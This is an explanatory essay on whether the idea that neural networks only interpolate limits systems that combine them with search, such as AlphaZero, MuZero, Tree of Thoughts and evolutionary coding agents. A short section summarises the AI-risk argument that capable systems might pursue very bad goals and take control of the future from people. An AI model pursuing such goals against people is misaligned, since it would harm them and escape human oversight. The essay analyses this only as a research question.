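# Does the claim that neural networks only interpolate apply to systems that combine them with search?

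## The interpolation objection and the step from network to system

The interpolation objection is the claim that neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, only fill in gaps between the examples in their training data, and so cannot produce abilities or strategies beyond those examples. It matters to debates about dangerous AI because arguments for the danger usually assume a machine that can devise plans nobody taught it. In many of the most capable AI systems, though, the network is part of a larger procedure that proposes candidate answers, tests them and uses the results to choose what to try next. Even if the objection holds for the network, it may or may not hold for the whole system.

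*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. The program contains a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The training targets were the move probabilities that a lookahead search had arrived at and the actual winners of games the program played against itself. Adjusting the network until its outputs came close to these targets is fairly ordinary curve fitting, yet the program came to prefer corner sequences that were unknown to professional players. If fitting a curve to targets can only fill in between them, it is puzzling that the program produced anything new.

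A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An input enters as a list of numbers (a picture 28 pixels by 28 becomes a list of 784) and passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and then applies a simple bend. Training adjusts the parameters until the function roughly reproduces the training data, which are examples of inputs paired with the outputs the designers want. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that with the most common kind of bend, the finished function is a patchwork of flat pieces joined at their edges, so networks are in a literal sense sophisticated curve fitters.

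The terms interpolation and extrapolation predate neural networks and describe estimates made from a fitted curve. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can interpolate a decent guess for one o'clock, but a guess for midnight would be extrapolation, and probably a bad one. A search loop is the procedure around the network that repeatedly proposes, tests and chooses options. The whole system is the network, the loop, and any rules, tools or checkers the loop uses. In AlphaGo Zero, the loop looks ahead through possible continuations of the game, and the rules of Go determine who has won.

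### What Marcus and Chollet claim

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this objection since the 1990s, usually citing an experiment he ran in 1997. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) describes how he trained small networks to output the same binary number they were given, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned the examples and also gave correct answers for some new even numbers, such as 6 and 14. They failed every time on odd numbers, with one network outputting 14 when given 15.

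This happened because even numbers in binary end in 0. The last output digit was therefore always 0 during training, and no example showed that it should copy its input. Marcus called the cloud of points around the training examples the "training space" and concluded that networks generalize inside it and fail outside it. Adding units or layers did not help. He has since made the same point in terms of outliers. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* discusses the crash of a driverless car that encountered an overturned double trailer, which its training had not prepared it for.

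How much the odd-number example proves is debatable. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), a paper on language processing, argues that the task is surprisingly easy to solve and that the problem it illustrates occurs throughout machine learning. It suggests using a model whose structure links distant regions of the input space. For instance, a network that applies one shared rule to every digit can learn from the other digits how to handle the last one. Marcus acknowledges something similar: image networks usually have a built-in rule that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture, which solves one class of problems like his, though not the general one. So where the training space ends depends partly on the network's design.

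François Chollet, who created the software library Keras and a set of puzzles meant to resist memorization, reaches a similar conclusion from geometry. His 2017 essay *The limitations of deep learning* compares the data to a crumpled sheet of paper. Each layer of a network makes one small uncrumpling movement, until different kinds of example are separated. Every movement has to be smooth, and the network needs examples spread densely over the sheet to learn the right ones. It can then give good answers for inputs very like the training examples, which Chollet calls local generalization. He argues that people can generalize much further. By his account, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers with a physical theory need one or a few.

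Chollet's essay also predicted that no amount of data would let a deep learning model read a description of a software product and write the code for it. Language models now do this routinely, so Chollet was wrong about that particular limit. Evidently, we can't tell from the geometric argument alone which tasks are too far from the training data for a model to do.

By 2024 the position had become more careful. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet still described a language model as a big parametric curve capable only of local generalization, but granted that interpolation can be creative. Blending two familiar tunes, for example, may produce a tune nobody has heard. Because an output can be new to people and still be close to what a network learned, the fact that AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences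 surprised professionals does not by itself refute the objection. The program had played millions of games against itself, and those games were its training data. The objection rules out a capability or strategy too far from the training data for blending to reach.

### Two senses of interpolation

"Too far" needs a definition, and the best-known attempt to supply one makes the objection come out false. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the convex hull of the data. Imagine nails in a board with a rubber band stretched around them; the hull is everything inside the band. In more dimensions it is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. A network interpolates, on this definition, when a new input falls inside the hull or on its boundary, and otherwise it extrapolates. (Machine learning researchers also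 speak of an "interpolation regime" when a network fits its training data with zero error, which is a different matter altogether.)

A theorem of Bárány and Füredi from 1988 then does most of the work. Draw $N$ training points at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions, and draw one more. As $d$ grows, the chance that the extra point lands inside the hull of the others goes to 1 if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

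and to 0 if $N$ is smaller than that. The theorem is about a limit, but the formula gives an idea of the scale. At 100 dimensions it comes to about 11 trillion points. At 784, the size of that small picture, it is around $10^{115}$, which is out of the question. The intuition is that a point escapes the hull as soon as it is more extreme than every training point in a single direction, and high-dimensional space has a great many directions.

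Real data behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took standard collections of handwritten digits and photographs and found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they included more pixels. The share also fell inside a trained image network, where the data are arranged more tidily. The network described each picture with 512 numbers, from which they picked some at random. With 10 of the numbers, about 90% or more of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the figure was 14% for the digits and 1% or less for the photographs. The share can be just as low when the data lie on a thin curved surface within the larger space, even a one-dimensional one, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole surface.

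This refutes the objection only if the objection is taken literally. Networks work, and nearly everything they do is extrapolation, so they can extrapolate. But by this definition, a newly written 7 that looks like thousands of others counts as extrapolation because one of its strokes is slightly longer or fainter than in any training example. People who doubt that AI can invent strategies have larger departures from the training data in mind.

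Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies along these lines, with experiments. Suppose the training data are two points on a bent wire. A new point partway along the wire is between them in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside their convex hull, which is the straight line segment joining them. If the data lie on a curved surface, one should measure along the surface to judge whether a new point is between the training points.

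To find the surface, Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks to classify digits and small photographs, and looked at the last layer before the answer, which had 128 units. A second network, an autoencoder, learned to compress those 128 numbers into a few and then rebuild them. Feeding the rebuilt numbers back into the original network showed how much the compression had lost. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In a space that small, almost all the test images did lie inside the hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating by the 2021 definition.

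With a bottleneck of 16, only about half the test images fell inside the hull, and whether an image fell inside did not reliably predict whether the network got it right. Distance to the nearest training example was a much better predictor. Both inside and outside the hull, the networks tended to get close images right and distant ones wrong, and this pattern was generally stronger in the better networks.

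Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that techniques for reducing dimensions tend to make data look more interpolated than they are. For example, every corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the rest, but eight popular techniques produced flat pictures that hid this. This gives some reason to doubt the finding about hulls. It gives much less reason to doubt the finding about distance, because Bonnasse-Gahot saw the same pattern in the original 128 numbers, before any reduction. The larger limitation is that Bonnasse-Gahot tested small image classifiers and limited the conclusion to simple models of that sort. A language model with billions of parameters might behave differently.

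Freeborn judges that both sides are probably right, because most of what networks do is extrapolation relative to the hull but close to interpolation relative to the learned surface, and they are likely to do badly beyond that surface. That seems correct. The hull sense is too strict to be useful in the dispute over new strategies, which is about the looser claim that a network answers a new case by blending what it learned from nearby training cases, and does worse the further the new case is from them.

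The looser sense requires someone to define "nearby" before checking whether the answer was right. Otherwise every success counts as interpolation by definition. Patel raised this objection with Chollet, who answered that interpolation cannot handle every kind of novelty, or language models would already be generally intelligent. Bonnasse-Gahot's distances meet this requirement because they can be computed without knowing the network's answer. It is much less clear how to measure the distance between a mathematical proof and a library of earlier proofs.

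A theorem by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos may look like the missing measure. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, restate and extend it. For a network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps that reduce the error, the answer to a new input $x$ has the form

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = b(x) + \sum_n a_n(x)\,K(x, x_n)$$

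Here $b(x)$ is what the network would have answered before training, the sum runs over the training examples $x_n$, $K$ measures how similar the new input is to each of them, and the $a_n$ are weights. Each training step shifts the parameters to reduce the error on some example, which also changes the answer on $x$ by an amount that depends on how much the two answers rely on the same parameters. Adding up these changes gives the formula.

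So there is an exact sense in which a trained network compares each new case with its training cases, but the result is weaker than it sounds. The similarity $K$ is learned in training, and it may be high for two inputs that look nothing alike to a person. The weights also depend on $x$, which Courtois and colleagues admit is hard to interpret. And the theorem applies equally to networks that master their task and networks that don't. In the paper's experiments, the networks solved the simplest problems completely, but on a harder one, recovering a shape from its outline, they failed on samples too unlike the training set. Even if we describe what networks do as blending, we have to find out by experiment how far they can generalize by blending.

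### What AI can do and what it would aim at

The interpolation objection concerns what AI systems could do, not what they would try to do, and arguments about AI risk need claims about both. Before criticizing the usual argument, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out its three main claims, which are that superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, that those goals are likely to be very bad by human standards, and that systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from people. The interpolation objection challenges the third claim. If networks cannot go beyond their training data, and nothing else in the system compensates, a system with terrible goals might lack the inventiveness to do much to achieve them.

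A system can have a goal without much capability, or be very capable while people choose its goal. A thermostat has a target of sorts but no inventiveness. Grace describes AI systems that could do nearly all the intellectual work on a problem while a person looks at the objective and decides what to ask for. AlphaGo Zero found new ways to play in the corner, but its designers fixed its objective when they chose to score games by who won. Evidence that such systems can find new strategies therefore weakens one reason for dismissing the danger, but it doesn't show that any system would use new strategies against people.

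### From the part to the whole

Written out, the step from network to system looks like this:

1. The network only interpolates between its training cases.
2. The system's outputs come from the network.
3. So the system only interpolates between the network's training cases.

Even if premise 1 is true in the looser sense, the conclusion depends on what "come from" means in premise 2. If it means only that the network contributes to every output, for example by suggesting moves for the search to examine, then premise 2 is true of many systems, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that an output contains nothing except what the network's blending put there, then the conclusion follows, but premise 2 is a strong claim about how the system works that needs an argument.

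A ruler shows why the difference between a part and the whole system matters. A single reading from a 30-centimetre ruler can't exceed 30 centimetres, but a person can measure a whole room by laying the ruler end to end, marking where it stopped each time and keeping count. The ruler's limit on length therefore doesn't apply to the ruler combined with this procedure. If the ruler is one per cent too short, though, every room will measure about one per cent too long, however carefully the person counts, so this defect does carry over. The measurement "comes from" the ruler in both cases, so that description isn't enough to determine which limits carry over. To find out, one has to look at what the procedure does with the part.

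Chollet does not apply the objection to every system that contains a neural network. A LessWrong post, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, quotes him as saying that language models cannot adapt to novelty, at least until they are used in a search loop or learn during the task. In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus recommends combining neural networks with classical AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and symbols. So two of the people best known for premise 1 do not clearly accept the conclusion for every kind of system.

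Researchers who accept some version of premise 1 can take three views of systems that combine networks with search. The first is that search takes the whole system beyond what its network can do alone, because the loop tries things the network would not have settled on and keeps what passes the test. The second is that the whole system has its network's limits, because the network determines which candidates the loop considers and often how they are scored, much as the short ruler makes every measurement wrong. The third is that hybrid systems do succeed, but engineers' need to add search is evidence that the objection was right about networks alone.

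## How a search loop is built around a network

All three views depend on what a loop does with its network's outputs. AlphaZero is a useful example because its loop has few parts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learns chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Its network has the same two outputs as AlphaGo Zero's. The policy prior assigns a probability to each possible move before any search, and the value estimate runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

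The program could simply play the move with the highest prior. Instead it uses both outputs to guide a lookahead search.

### Tree search, one simulation at a time

The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current position, each branch is a possible move, and each move leads to a position with branches of its own. The tree starts with only the root and grows by one position in each pass, or simulation:

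1. Select. Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, then does the same at the next position, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. Expand. It adds the legal moves from that position as new branches. Each starts with its prior from the network, no visits and a value of 0.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the value of the new position. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the result instead.
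4. Back up. The program carries this value back along the path to the root. For every branch on the path, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average value. (A position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign flips from one level to the next.)

The last step matters most for looking ahead. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), which studies a recent variant, describes how the new information from each expansion travels back to the root before the next simulation begins. A trap ten moves deep can therefore change which first move looks best. Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo Zero run 1,600 simulations before each move on the real board, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose its move based on how often the search had visited each option.

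The score in the selection step is

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and $P$ is the move's prior. $n$ is the number of times the search has tried this move from this position, and $N$ is the number of times it has tried any move from this position. The designers set the constant $c$, which controls how much the second term matters compared with $Q$.

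The second term is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high prior and the search has rarely tried. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it and grows slowly while the search tries other moves. The search mostly follows the prior at first and the values it has found later.

### How long an unlikely move goes untried

Suppose a position has two legal moves and $c$ is 1.5. Move A has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.10 however often the search tries it. Move B has a prior of 0.01. It is worth 0.50, but nothing in the tree reflects this until the search has tried it, so its $Q$ starts at 0. The search begins with A. After $N$ simulations, all of them on A, the scores are

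$$\text{A: } 0.10 + 1.5 \times 0.99 \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0 + 1.5 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{N}$$

A's bonus keeps falling and B's keeps rising. B's score overtakes A's after about 190 simulations, when both are close to 0.207. Trying B once raises its value to 0.50, and the search then picks B every time until about simulation 2,700. In a search of 1,600 simulations, A ends with 191 visits and B with 1,409, even though the network's initial probabilities favored A by 99 to 1.

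This depends heavily on how small B's prior is and how good A looks. The table gives the approximate number of simulations before the search first tries B.

| Value of A | B's prior is 0.01 | B's prior is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 190 | 460,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| −0.10 | 50 | 215 |

With a prior of 0.0001 and A worth 0.10, the search would have to run almost 300 times as long as AlphaGo Zero's whole search for one move before it tried B. It tries B much sooner when A looks bad. Untried moves start at 0, the value of an even game, so as soon as the network's preferred move seems to be losing, almost any other move has a better score. This kind of search therefore explores unlikely moves most when the likely ones are failing, and is much less likely to find a brilliant move when an ordinary one is good enough.

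So the prior limits a finite search, but any move with a prior above zero is eventually tried, as B's bonus grows with $\sqrt{N}$. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that tree search of this general kind converges on the result of perfect play. That convergence requires unlimited simulations, and real programs stop after hundreds or thousands.

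AlphaGo Zero's designers got around part of the problem by adding random noise to the priors at the root during training. They mixed three parts prior with one part noise, so any legal move might get a large boost. If the noise raises B's prior from 0.0001 to 0.05, the search tries B after about 25 simulations instead of 460,000. The noise affects only the root, however, so a plan that depends on an unlikely move five turns later gets no such help until the game reaches that turn.

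Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the selection rule amounts to. Let $y_a$ be the share of visits that goes to move $a$. The search approximately finds the shares that maximize

$$\sum_a Q_a\, y_a \;-\; \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(P, y)$$

The first part is the expected value of a move drawn according to those shares. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. So the search maximizes value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty's weight, $\lambda_N$, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the two-move example, it is about 0.15 after 100 simulations and 0.04 after 1,600. The search therefore follows its network less closely as computation increases.

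Visit counts can also lag behind what the search has found. After 200 simulations in the example, B has only 9 visits, under 5% of the total, even though the tree already holds its value of 0.50. The exact solution to the formula would give B about 74% at that point. Grill and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the visit counts with the exact solution, which performed better than the counts, especially in short searches.

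Another fix is Gumbel AlphaZero. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that this variant guarantees an improvement on the prior even when simulations are few, which the original algorithm does not. The variant samples candidate moves according to the prior, divides the simulations among them, and repeatedly drops the weaker ones until one is left. A promising candidate is less likely to go unexamined, but a move with a prior of 0.0001 will seldom be a candidate.

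### Training the network on the search's choices

A search that finds move B has improved one decision in one game. AlphaZero makes the improvement last by training the network to imitate the search. The program plays both sides of a game and searches before every move. For each position it records the share of visits that each move received, written $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program attaches the result $z$ to every position in the game (+1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player lost). Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

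$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; k\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate $v$, which trains the network to predict who will win. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p$ match the search's visit shares. The third term, scaled by a small constant $k$, discourages very large parameters, which reduces the risk that the network memorizes particular games.

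In the two-move example, the network gave A and B probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and a search of 1,600 simulations gave them 12% and 88% of its visits. The second term of the loss is about 4.06. It would fall to 0.37 if the network's probabilities matched the visits, so training moves B's prior from 0.01 towards 0.88. With the old network, the search took 190 simulations to find B. The new network ranks B first, so the next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with B and can spend its simulations on what happens afterwards.

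Fairly ordinary curve fitting could lead to corner sequences that professionals did not know because the training targets were better than the network's own outputs. Each target either summarized a search of hundreds of positions or recorded the result of a finished game. Fitting these targets improved the network, which improved the search, which produced better targets. Silver and colleagues started this cycle from random play, and the best network so far played 25,000 games in each round. A new network took over only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped that test and kept updating a single network.

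The cycle may not improve the network. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), the search improves on the network's choices as long as its value estimates are accurate enough. Another limit, which Grill and colleagues point out, is that the training target improves only for moves that the search has tried at least once. If the search never visits B, the network learns nothing about B from the search, and B's prior may stay low in the next round as well.

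### Where the rules come in

AlphaZero started with no training data, and its designers supplied the rules of its games as ordinary code. Schrittwieser and colleagues list three ways the search uses this code: to work out the position that follows a move, to determine which moves are legal, and to recognize when the game is over. The rules also determine who has won each training game. That result is the only evaluation in the process that does not depend on the network's own estimates, and every value estimate ultimately derives from it.

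MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, is evidence that search can take a system beyond its network without exact rules inside the search. It searches with a learned model. A network takes a possible move and a list of numbers representing the current position, and outputs a new list for the next position. Other parts of the network predict the priors and the value from that list. The search uses the legal moves only at the root and has no rule for detecting the end of a game. MuZero still matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi.

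MuZero still received information from outside the network, but it came from the games MuZero played. Each real move produced a real position, and each finished game produced a real result. Training used these to correct the model. So a system can do its lookahead with a purely learned model, provided that the model is regularly trained on real outcomes.

### Sampling with an exact checker

Many loops around language models are much simpler than AlphaZero's. The program asks the model for a complete answer many times over and passes each one to an exact checker, a test that is right by construction. A proof checker is an example, since it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

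$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 95% in 3,000. Someone who asked the model once would probably conclude that it could not solve the problem, even though the whole system, using the same network, would nearly always solve it in 3,000 attempts. But if $p$ is one in a million, 3,000 attempts succeed only 0.3% of the time, and if $p$ is zero, no number of attempts will help.

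The chance $p$ that a complete attempt succeeds falls quickly as solutions get longer. If a solution has 20 steps and the model has a 1-in-10 chance of getting each one right, it will produce a correct solution about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If the checker can test each step as the model writes it, the model needs only about 10 tries per step, or about 200 in all.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made the same point in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief working blindly would have to try half of the $10^{20}$ combinations on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. Simon concluded that a problem solver can be selective only through feedback from its environment. Some of this feedback comes from trying a path and seeing what happens,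 and some from experience of similar problems. In AlphaZero, the values in the tree supply the first kind and the prior supplies the second.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, give a version of this for text generators. Their generator writes a string of $D$ zeros and ones at random, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Producing that string takes $D \cdot 2^D$ calls to the generator on average if only complete strings are checked, and $2D$ if each digit is checked as it is generated. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

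The step checker in this example has to determine whether a partial string can still become an acceptable whole. A click from the safe gives the same guarantee, but most exact checkers don't. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may lead nowhere, and the rules of chess allow plenty of terrible moves. Botta and colleagues also prove that finding an answer can be very hard even when checking a finished one is easy. Their example is choosing weights from a list that add up to a given total. Anyone can check a proposed choice by addition, yet no known method finds one quickly in every case.

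Most systems judge partial solutions with a learned evaluator, a network that scores candidates and can itself be wrong. AlphaZero's value estimate comes from one. Botta and colleagues trained another for their experiments on computer code, and they warn that its accuracy probably depends on how far out of distribution a partial answer is, meaning how much it differs from the training cases. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies how generation can amplify an evaluator's errors, and when letting the model erase some of its text prevents this.

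### How far choosing the best sample can go

When no exact checker is available, a program can use best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers from the model and keeps the one an evaluator scores highest. One can calculate how far this can move the system's output from what the model would normally write.

The usual measure is again the KL divergence, this time between the distribution of the chosen answers and the distribution of the model's ordinary answers. Suppose that the model has a huge number of possible answers, each very unlikely, and rank them all by score, so that $u = 0$ is the worst and $u = 1$ the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The best of $N$ falls below $u$ only if all $N$ samples do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density at $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen answers:

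$$\log N + (N-1)\,\overline{\log u} \;=\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of $N$ samples.

Researchers often quoted this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, drawing more samples can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing as $N$ increases. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the $N$ samples.

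For $N = 1{,}000$ the limit is about 5.9, which is the divergence needed to turn an outcome with a probability of 1 in 370 into a certainty. The limit grows with the logarithm of $N$, so a million samples raise it only to 12.8. The system also can't choose an answer that never appeared among the samples, so if an answer has probability $p$ in each sample, the system chooses it with probability at most $Np$.

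Choosing at every step is far more powerful than choosing among complete solutions, because the limits for the separate steps add up. With a budget of 200 steps of writing, the program could write 10 complete versions of the 20-step solution and keep the best, for a limit of 1.4. It could instead write 10 versions of each step and keep the best each time, for a limit of $20 \times 1.4$, or about 28. The first limit is enough to make a 1-in-4 outcome certain, and the second is enough for a 1-in-1.5-trillion outcome. Whether the second method produces a useful solution depends on whether the program's evaluator can recognize a good step.

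Every answer chosen by sampling had some probability under the model from the start, so in a sense sampling can only bring out what is already in the model, as these limits are sometimes taken to show. But an answer with a probability of one in a thousand may still be one that no person has written down, and the formula doesn't measure novelty. The formula also assumes that the model's distribution stays the same, but in many loops it changes because the program shows the model the results of its earlier attempts.

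### Three loops around language models

A language model generates text one word or piece of a word at a time. Its policy prior is the probability it assigns to each continuation, which can be as long as a whole line of reasoning or a whole program. The three common kinds of loop differ most in where they get information that was not in the training data.

The method most similar to AlphaZero's search is a tree search over partial reasoning. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Tree of Thoughts* on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A program prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to propose several possible first equations. It then prompted the same model to rate whether the remaining numbers could make 24, using the labels "sure", "maybe"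 and "impossible". The program kept the five best candidates and repeated the process for the second and third equations.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its working in a single pass and 74% with the tree search. The search still solved 45% when it kept only one candidate at each step. Yao and colleagues also drew 100 single-pass solutions for each game, and at least one was right in 49% of the games. If every attempt at every game had had the same 4% chance of success, that figure would have been about 98%. The model's chances evidently varied widely between games, and on about half of them they were so low that 100 attempts found no solution. Repeated sampling helps most with problems that a model sometimes gets right, and an average success rate doesn't show which problems those are.

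Hardly any new information entered this loop. The problem supplied four numbers and the instructions supplied the rules, but the model did all the proposing, arithmetic and judging. The gain came from using the model's abilities differently. Tree search could drop a bad start, whereas about 60% of the single-pass solutions had already gone wrong by the end of the first equation and could not recover. Another method in the same experiment added outside information by telling the model whether its answer was correct. It allowed up to ten revisions but solved only 27% of the problems. Tree search could also use outside information if ordinary code checked the arithmetic and the use of each number. The loop would then apply the rules exactly, much as AlphaZero does.

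Evolutionary program search gets much more from outside the network. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes its common form. A person writes a task description and an evaluator that runs and scores programs. The loop keeps an archive of programs, picks one or more as parents, and gives them to a language model along with their scores and any error messages. The model writes a changed version, the evaluator runs and scores it, and the loop adds the new program and its score to the archive. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve established this approach and have improved on known results in mathematics.

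The search loop gets new information by running programs. Every line of a program meant to pack circles into a square may resemble code in the training data, but if nobody has run that exact program before, its score is a new fact. That score influences which programs go into the model's next prompt. Because the prompt changes each time, the best-of-$N$ limit does not apply to the run as a whole. A rare improvement becomes the starting point for later attempts, as a correctly set dial does on the defective safe.

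The search still wastes most of its attempts. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each and traced the best program in each run back through its parents to the original. The typical chain was only six programs long for mathematical tasks and four for competitive programming.

A tool-using agent has the most open-ended source of information. It is a language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next action. Suppose an agent has to repair a website that keeps crashing. It reads the error log, opens the file named in the log, finds a setting that an engineer changed last week, corrects it, and runs the site's tests. The model's training data could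 not have included last week's change, so the agent had to learn of it by observation.

Unlike the other loops, an agent loop may have no score to measure its progress. Tests can provide an exact check on what they cover, but a web page or a customer's reply is just more text for the agent to interpret. Agents also can't always undo their actions. AlphaZero can abandon a line of play because it has only simulated the moves, but an agent can't unsend an email. Some scaffolds get around this by working on copies and running several attempts in parallel, which makes them more like tree search.

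The loops also differ in how new information affects the next attempt. In AlphaZero, it can bypass the network. Once the search has found that B is worth 0.50, arithmetic directs the next simulations to B, even if the network still gives it a prior of 0.01. In evolutionary search, ordinary code compares the scores, but the model has to turn a high-scoring program into a better one. In a simple agent, the next attempt depends entirely on how the model interprets what it has observed. If the log contains the line that explains a crash, that line helps only if the network responds to it with a useful next step.

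## The view that search takes the whole system beyond its network

People who think search takes a system beyond its network mostly base their argument on the training cycle, in which a network like AlphaZero's learns to imitate its own searches. Without this cycle, the system would lose whatever its searches discovered when the game ended.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) argue in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program escapes the limits of human knowledge because it "becomes its own teacher", whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo began by copying human players. A network that learns to copy experts has no better targets than the experts' moves, and Silver and colleagues thought this might limit how well it could play. In self-play, the targets come from search and can keep improving as the network does. The interpolation objection depends on the training data being a fixed region that the network can't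 leave, but in self-play that region changes as the network improves.

AlphaGo Zero's training set changed during training, because the network learned only from positions in the most recent 500,000 games. The first training run produced 4.9 million games, so by the end about nine-tenths of them had dropped out of the set, including the nearly random ones from the start. To keep the games varied, the program picked each of its first 30 moves at random, with odds set by the search's visit counts.

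### AlphaGo Zero's results

DeepMind trained the program from scratch twice. In the first run, it took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours, it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of that match and won all 100 games. In the second run, the program used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and played 29 million games against itself over 40 days.

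Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move. They entered AlphaGo Zero both with search and as a network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability. They reported the results as Elo ratings, which chess players also use.

| Entrant | Search during play | Training | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
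| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | Self-play only | 3,055 |

Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player is rated $D$ points above another, the standard formula gives the stronger player's chance of winning as

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A gap of 200 Elo points corresponds to winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero is rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, which corresponds to winning 87% of games, and it won 89 games in a separate 100-game match between them. AlphaGo Zero with search is rated 2,130 points above its network alone, a gap at which the network would win about one game in 210,000.

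The exact odds don't mean much, because nobody played anything like 210,000 games to check them, and the rating method infers large gaps from games between opponents closer in strength. But the gap between AlphaGo Zero's two entries is slightly larger than the one between AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, and the finished AlphaGo Zero. Both entries used the same network with the same parameters, so the network's own playing strength clearly did not limit the system's.

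In a second comparison, which isolates the effect of the training data, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. It chose the human player's move in about 60% of the test positions, more than any earlier program. It also predicted professionals' moves and the winners of their games better than the self-play network did. Yet when both networks played with search, the self-play network overtook the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggested that the self-play network might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play, since it was better at winning but worse at predicting human moves.

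AlphaGo Master's result is harder to interpret. Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by a wide margin. It also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the loss. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, which suggests that a system can surpass human play through self-play even when it starts from human games.

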